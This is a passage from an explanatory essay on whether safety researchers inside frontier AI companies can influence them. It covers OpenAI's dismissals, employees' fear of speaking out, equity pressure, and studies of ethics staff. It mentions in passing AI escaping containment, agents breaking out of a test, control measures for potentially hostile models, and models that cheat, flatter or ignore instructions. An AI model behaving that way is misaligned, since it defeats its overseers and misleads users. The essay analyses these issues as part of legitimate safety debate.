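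Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said the alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about preparedness that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He said staff did this all the time, and that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him instead of warning him again because of the security memo. The company denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal.

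Like Aschenbrenner, Balesni says that he removed the sensitive details and followed normal practice. But Aschenbrenner described a direct link between a complaint to the board and his dismissal, and none of the three employees dismissed in 2026 has described anything so specific. Aschenbrenner may also have been unpopular for reasons unrelated to security, because he was an ally of Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months before Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

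Two disputed cases in two and a half years weaken both sides' accounts of the norms, though they do not establish a pattern of retaliation. After 2024, experienced safety staff could have known that OpenAI might dismiss someone for sharing a document they considered harmless. OpenAI knew that its staff thought such sharing was normal, and it had more than two years to tell them exactly what they could not share.

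### Influence that rests on custom

OpenAI did not need to change any rule to end the three employees' influence. It would have to rewrite its published guidelines to remove the head of safety's new veto over training runs, and outsiders could compare the two versions. But it can withdraw the customary permission to talk to METR in a single meeting without announcing the change, so the remaining staff have to work it out from what happened to their colleagues.

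Researchers who don't know which outside conversations OpenAI objects to may well overcorrect. Suppose a researcher has 20 useful conversations a year with outside safety groups, and OpenAI would object to two of them. If she knows which two, she can skip them and keep the other 18. If she doesn't, and could lose her job and her unsold shares over a mistake, she might keep only the five that seem completely safe. The company would then lose 13 conversations it didn't object to, and it might not notice, because researchers don't report conversations they decided not to have.

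OpenAI has good reasons to keep some information confidential. A frontier model's training methods are worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and an account of how agents broke out of a test could help someone repeat the attack. Some of that information would also speed up other developers, which most safety researchers don't want. An employee can't be the only judge of what is harmless, since she may not know what a competitor has already worked out. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders who work inside a company will come across secrets by accident. They suggest supervision, vetting, waiting periods before an assessor joins a rival, and a dedicated liaison appointed by the company. Korbak was doing something close to the liaison's job, apparently before OpenAI had settled its rules.

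The letter says that remaining colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang wrote that the message to them was to keep quiet or "you could be next". The three had obviously been talking to people who still worked at OpenAI, but they had a grievance, and frightened colleagues are the most likely to contact someone who has just lost a job. Silence among staff is hard to measure, and there is no public survey or count of internal reports that would test the claim.

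Some of the reluctance in late 2026 may predate the October dismissals. In 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

Public behaviour since then has been mixed. In early September several OpenAI researchers argued about Astra's architecture under their own names. In November employees were still willing to tell Axios about their doubts over unreleased models, but they did so anonymously. The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni may have been the reason, but the employees would probably have wanted anonymity anyway, because unreleased models are a more sensitive subject than a technique that The Information had already described.

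It would be more dangerous for employees to stop raising concerns inside the company than to stop speaking to the press, as the unshared warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in suggest. OpenAI has since promised clearer escalation rules, but these depend on employees believing that it is safe to report something odd. If their scope allows it, the embedded assessors could check whether employees believe this by asking them in confidence and comparing the number of concerns raised before and after October.

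## The arguments for and against relying on safety staff inside the companies

People who fear advanced AI were arguing about whether to take safety jobs at the companies building it long before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Defenders of these jobs think a few insiders can make even a careless company noticeably safer. Critics think the company will change the insiders more than they change it, and will benefit from their reputations. Both sides accept that safety staff rarely have the final say, so they mostly disagree about how much insiders can do without it.

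### Ten people at a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made the case for safety staff inside AI companies. A very cautious company might aim for a less than 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, but he thought competition would probably stop companies from meeting that standard. He therefore planned for a company that is in a hurry, incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it, but where ten employees are seriously worried about misaligned AI.

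These ten have little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them. But in a start-up where people mostly do what they think needs doing, they can still build a good deal. Their safeguards have to use few resources and not interfere with other people's work, because the company will remove anything that slows its engineers down. A safeguard can be complicated if their own team handles the complexity. This is one reason Shlegeris favours AI control, which aims to contain a model that might be hostile. He also wanted the ten to collect evidence of danger, and outsiders to do research that the ten could bring into the company.

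Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected in the comments that almost every useful safeguard disrupts someone's workflow. The one exception he could imagine was checking the company's internal use of its models after the fact, which would disrupt only a little work. Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers tend to move on once a system barely works, so any later change might break it. A defender of the plan replied that Shah was generalising from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most.

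Google's probes for detecting hacking requests give some support to both views. The safety team got a cheap safeguard into Gemini, roughly as Shlegeris predicted, but doing so required cooperation from people who ran the product. A team that had to avoid bothering anyone would probably have published a paper without getting the probes into Gemini.

They also disagreed about how much computing power the safety staff would get. Ten people at a company with 1,000 researchers are 1% of the staff, but Shlegeris sometimes imagined them with 3% of the compute, because managers might approve projects such as internal monitoring for several reasons at once. Shah estimated about 0.3%, because safety teams use less compute than the teams making models more capable, and the company would value their work less. At a company with 100,000 chips, 3% is 3,000 chips and 0.3% is 300. OpenAI's treatment of the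 Superalignment team suggests that Shah was closer. But Shah thought 300 chips would still be enough for useful work, so this disagreement matters less than the one about workflow.

Other commenters described ways the company might leave the ten with nothing to do. Managers could keep information within separate teams, or decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. A small trusted group might also use AI to do most of the important research without telling anyone else. It also matters who the ten are, and a defender of the plan conceded that some of them would need political skill that is unusual among safety researchers.

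Shlegeris has since become less enthusiastic. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), he still thought that a few people installing safeguards that require little sacrifice from the company were reasonably likely to reduce the risk significantly. But he had become relatively more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He worried that taking the company's point of view had made him think too much about how to use weak influence and too little about how to cause major changes.

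He also explained why pressure from employees may produce the wrong safeguards. An expert who can threaten to resign will ask for whatever reduces the risk most for the effort involved, and she can check whether she got it. A company trying to calm many employees who haven't thought much about the subject will choose whatever calms them with the least effort. It may then make a public pledge instead of building a monitor that employees would never see. OpenAI's June 2026 statement about political donations pleased some staff before the company's president had agreed to stop giving, which shows how little it can take to reassure employees.

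### Distance from the deployed model

Another argument for working inside is that a safety method only helps once it is built into a system people use. An outside researcher has to publish the method, hope the right engineer reads it, and persuade that engineer to use it. Inside the company, someone in the researcher's management line has the job of making that case. This matters especially to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, because outside research may arrive too late.

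Critics answer that many of the most promising ideas came from outside the companies. Redwood Research, for example, developed AI control, which Google DeepMind later included among the safety measures for Gemini 4 Argon. New employees usually join an existing project, so someone with an unusual idea may have more freedom to pursue it elsewhere.

The history of AI control supports the critics' claim that safety techniques can be invented outside the companies, but someone at Google DeepMind still had to make the idea work in the company's systems. The case for joining a company is therefore stronger for someone who likes engineering and negotiation than for someone whose main strength is new theory.

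### What colleagues feel able to say

Some people hope that respected insiders can change which opinions their colleagues are willing to express. An engineer can dismiss an outside critic as ignorant of how the work is done more easily than a colleague who helped train the model. One sceptic said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, said openly that they would prefer everyone to stop. A critic of the companies agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but said that even 12 respected employees at one company would have an effect over time.

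More than 1,100 people signed the July 2026 petition. They asked for the ability to slow down later, which is much milder than asking to be shut down, so the petition doesn't refute the sceptic. But it does show that it had become ordinary for employees to express worry about the pace of AI. It is less clear whether this changes decisions, since Anthropic's staff could already speak unusually freely about the danger and the company kept training new models.

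### What the company gets from its safety staff

Critics point out that managers can take back nearly everything an insider has. They can cut a team's compute, reassign its members or dismiss them, as OpenAI's safety staff found in 2024 and 2026. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues similarly about AI researchers in general that no employee may be able to stop a release alone, because leaders control the budgets and people who resign are replaced, often by others with similar ideas. It still argues that researchers could be powerful if they organised, because the companies value them so highly.

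A more serious charge is that safety staff make the company look responsible. Companies justify building dangerous systems partly by citing their safety research, which also helps them recruit idealistic engineers. On this view, if all the alignment researchers resigned together and publicly blamed the race between companies, politicians would start to ask what was wrong.

Defenders reply that a company could replace this source of credibility quite easily. Much of ordinary training consists of stopping a model from cheating, flattering its users or ignoring instructions. A company could describe this to politicians as alignment research, and most of the people who do it aren't especially worried about catastrophe and wouldn't resign. Companies also have easier ways to earn goodwill than studying a danger that many people find strange.

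This reply is awkward for the people who make it, because if a company loses little when its safety researchers leave, threatening to leave gives them little leverage. They have more leverage if their presence does reassure politicians and recruits. A safety researcher who wants influence should probably hope that the critics are right about her usefulness to the company, and be willing to use it as leverage.

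The critics' last general argument is that people overestimate their influence on an organisation and underestimate its influence on them. Someone who joins a group of 50 hears from 49 colleagues, but she is only one of the 49 people each of them hears from. She may be unusually persuasive, but most new employees aren't. The group's influence on her is also hard for her to notice, because a belief absorbed from colleagues feels the same as one reached by thinking.

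But colleagues can also be right, and a newcomer who becomes less worried after a year may have been worn down or may have learned something about how the company trains its models. To tell the two apart, critics of these jobs suggest that she write down before she starts what would make her leave, live on much less than her salary, and keep close friends outside the industry. These precautions are sensible, although someone whose views have drifted may also find good reasons to revise what she wrote down.

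### Who would take the job instead

Defenders often argue that when someone refuses a safety job, the company hires the next candidate, who may care less about the risks. The person who refused then has to look for funding outside the company, where money is limited, and may take it from somebody else who would have done useful work.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that the next candidate would be much worse. Far more people want to join these safety teams than the companies can hire, and many of them are very worried about AI. If 200 such people apply for ten posts, the eleventh-best applicant is probably nearly as good as the tenth. If the tenth turns the job down, the company's safety work loses very little, and that person may contribute more somewhere that fewer people want to work.

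An engineer can always use the same reasoning to excuse harmful work, by saying that someone else would have made the model more powerful if she hadn't. That excuse is weak for jobs where good people are scarce. The company chose her because it expected her to do the job better than the next person, and if the job is harmful, doing it better causes more harm.

Shlegeris's answer depends on the company. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, depending on their skills, but he didn't apply this advice to Anthropic, where many others would install reasonable safeguards. Losing one of ten worried people matters more than losing one of 200. However, the companies where one more person would matter most are also likely to be the least pleasant for that person to work at. Shlegeris said that most of the people he knew who had left over a lack of caution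 did so mainly because they found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere.

### Pay and equity

Safety staff at these companies often own valuable shares, which gives them a reason not to delay a launch. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses a related problem, in which employees censor themselves when outside reviewers ask whether the company has followed its own rules. The paper warns that this problem is particularly important when everyone at the company gains from a launch or a rising valuation.

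A researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000 if her objection delayed a launch and the shares fell by 2%. If 500 of her colleagues had similar holdings, they would lose $50 million between them. She might accept her own loss but hesitate to impose losses on colleagues she knows personally. The paper suggests anonymous surveys, private interviews, and clear explanations of what confidentiality agreements allow. It also suggests bonuses for following the rules, which would offset some of the financial pressure not to object.

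Defenders reply that high pay can make people more independent. Someone with several years' salary in the bank can afford to resign, and Kokotajlo was willing to give up his shares to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. Savings make leaving easier, but shares that an employee will receive only if she stays make it harder, so a company that wants loyal staff will prefer to pay them in such shares.

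An October 2026 survey from a firm called Movchan Agency suggests that many people in the industry consider their equity before raising concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the results. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

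The 82% is less alarming than it looks. It would include both someone who once didn't mention that a chatbot got a date wrong and someone who kept quiet about a model that could help make a weapon. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the safety staff of frontier companies, who are paid to raise concerns. The survey is decent evidence that fear of losing money is a common reason for silence, but it can't show how many launches would have gone differently if these people had spoken up.

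It also doesn't show whether equity changes what people believe, which is the critics' deeper worry. Samuel Marks has observed that senior employees at AI companies tend to be more concerned about risk. This is slight evidence against that worry, since senior employees presumably own the most shares. But companies may have promoted people who could be very worried and keep working there anyway.

### What insiders know

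If employees learn things about AI that outsiders don't, their warnings and reassurances should both carry more weight. Shlegeris estimated the size of this advantage in his 2026 essay *How useful is the information you get*. He asked how far into the future he, as a well-connected outsider, would have to see to be as well informed as an employee. His median guess was two and a half months, and the company staff he had asked gave similar answers.

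Employees' knowledge advantage over outsiders used to be larger. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its first reasoning model secret for ten months. By early 2026, competition was pushing companies to release models soon after testing them. Employees also know little about rival companies, and their own company keeps some secrets from them. Shlegeris guessed that a technical employee still knows enough to be more than halfway from an outside researcher's knowledge to the chief executive's.

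He thought the most important inside knowledge was how a company trains its models to behave, what goes wrong, and how it fixes the problems. He thought it would also help to know how particular executives react to evidence of danger, which is not quite secret but is hard to judge from outside. Some of the employees he knew had moderately changed their views on misalignment after learning such things, while others said their views hadn't changed much.

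This effect is modest, so neither critics nor defenders can assume that an employee who becomes calmer or is confident has secretly learned something reassuring. The estimate of two and a half months is also for someone who talks to company researchers all the time. The gap is probably much wider for a senator's adviser or a journalist.

The gap between what employees know and what everyone outside the companies knows may have widened since then. Shlegeris predicted that companies would become more secretive if AI began to speed up their research, because a company with a clear lead has less reason to release its best model. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, employees know considerably more about what is coming than they did in the spring, and outsiders have more reason to want safety staff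 inside the companies.

### The cost of speaking publicly

Insiders who want to influence executives often avoid public criticism. They reason that senior managers who have to deal with an embarrassing headline may see the whole safety team as troublemakers and listen less when it raises a technical concern. A researcher who embarrasses the company on a podcast may also lose permission to give interviews. Those who hold this view recommend memos and internal discussion instead, because most colleagues never notice what a safety researcher says in public.

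Critics think safety researchers mislead the public when they keep their real opinions private. A researcher who believes her company is taking part in an insane race, but speaks publicly only about promising research, gives listeners the impression that scientists have the problem under control. If she would lose permission to speak by mentioning her real opinion in passing, the critics say, she should work somewhere else. Defenders answer that a press office's caution is weak evidence of whether a company's engineers will adopt a safeguard, because different people make those decisions.

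Staff can also remain afraid to speak after any real threat has gone. One researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind later described being afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, even during a period when they didn't much mind whether they left. In hindsight, there was often no particular consequence worth fearing. People in such a company may all keep quiet because everyone else does, in which case a few people speaking honestly could change the norm quite quickly.

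Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Nolan noted that people had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before Jacob Coxon, but that this time important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning. They didn't lose their jobs for it. OpenAI's October dismissals probably made its staff less willing to speak out, although the company denied that the dismissals were related to speaking out. The risk of criticizing a company publicly seems to depend a great deal on the employer, so a general rule for or against it isn't much use.

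*Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report wrongdoing, described interviews with current and former employees of frontier companies in 2025. Many didn't know about, understand or trust their company's internal system for reporting concerns, which is supposed to be a safer way to raise them. One expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Five of the six companies AIWI examined had not published their whistleblowing policies. The sixth, OpenAI, had published its policy only after the outcry over its exit agreements.

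AIWI didn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing group. Still, a system that employees are uncomfortable asking about won't collect many warnings, whether or not anyone would punish them.

Better data exist on what happens to whistleblowers in other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) randomly sampled 30 people from public lists of notable cases. Over 90% were insiders, and only 13% reported anonymously. Whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of 13 to 17 of the 30 (43% to 57%), and four received death threats. Lists of notable cases leave out employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem, so these figures very probably exaggerate the danger of an ordinary complaint. They are a fairer guide to what a safety researcher risks by taking a serious accusation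 outside the company.

### What interviews with ethics staff found

Technology companies employed people to raise awkward questions about AI problems, such as unfair or unexplained automated decisions, before most of these companies had large teams working on catastrophic risk. These employees had about as little authority over launches as Ines did. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events in 2022 and interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many refused, often because of confidentiality agreements or their company's lawyers.

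Hardly anyone at the companies was hostile to ethics work, but product teams that said they were happy to help then had no time before the launch. Managers set targets for users or revenue, and the ethics staff struggled to express a possible harm in comparable numbers. One intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by limiting the product that caused it, and he never saw evidence that strong. The testers who thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off had the same difficulty putting their concern into numbers.

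Frequent reorganisations made things worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months. An ethics worker who depends on knowing whom to ask can lose much of her influence when managers rearrange teams, even if nobody intends this. Shah's team at Google DeepMind, by contrast, benefits from the years Shah has had to build trust with the people who decide.

Some staff still found ways to succeed. One very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and presented herself as someone who could help them make a better product. Others built tools that were easy to use, or found out which member of a team the rest listened to and made sure that person was in the room. Nanda gives safety researchers similar advice, although the people in the study mostly worked on different risks.

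Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, came closer to asking whether any of this changes decisions. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies within the previous three years, and asked them separately about establishing new practices and influencing products. The staff often got companies to adopt review steps, documents and reusable tools, but these frequently failed to change what the product did.

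The interviewees could most easily persuade a product team by arguing that a change would satisfy a regulator or improve quality. Concerns that fitted neither argument usually got less attention. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the start-up term for the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

This finding fits the cases at frontier companies fairly well. Google adopted a monitor that blocks hacking requests, which is good for the product and helps with regulators. OpenAI mostly refused a request to give a fifth of its compute to a distant problem, which would have had neither benefit. The comparison has limits, because the chief executives of frontier companies talk publicly about AI causing a catastrophe, which gives their safety staff an argument that few ethics teams had in 2022.

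A newer interview study, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, September 2026), describes engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research who could readily name the risks of their systems and the safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority and support to add them. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of interviews, and the study wasn't limited to frontier companies or safety staff. It is most useful as a sign that the problem Ali and colleagues described persisted three years later.

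These studies measure what staff remember and believe about their influence. None counted how many launches a company delayed or changed after an objection, or compared those launches with ones nobody objected to. The nearest figure comes from an earlier survey, cited by Ali and colleagues, in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. But an auditor whose client ignored one recommendation out of 50 would give the same answer as one whose client ignored them all.

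AIWI has begun a more relevant survey with Coventry University, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate the concerns they raise, and AIWI has promised a report. Even good answers would give only the employees' side of each dispute. Measuring influence on decisions would require a company's own record of objections, made before each decision, and information on what the company then did. Embedded assessors could ask for such a record. It might show, for example, that staff had objected to 12 of a company's last 40 launches, and that the company had delayed or changed five of those 12 but only two of the other 28. That would be better evidence than anything either side has now.
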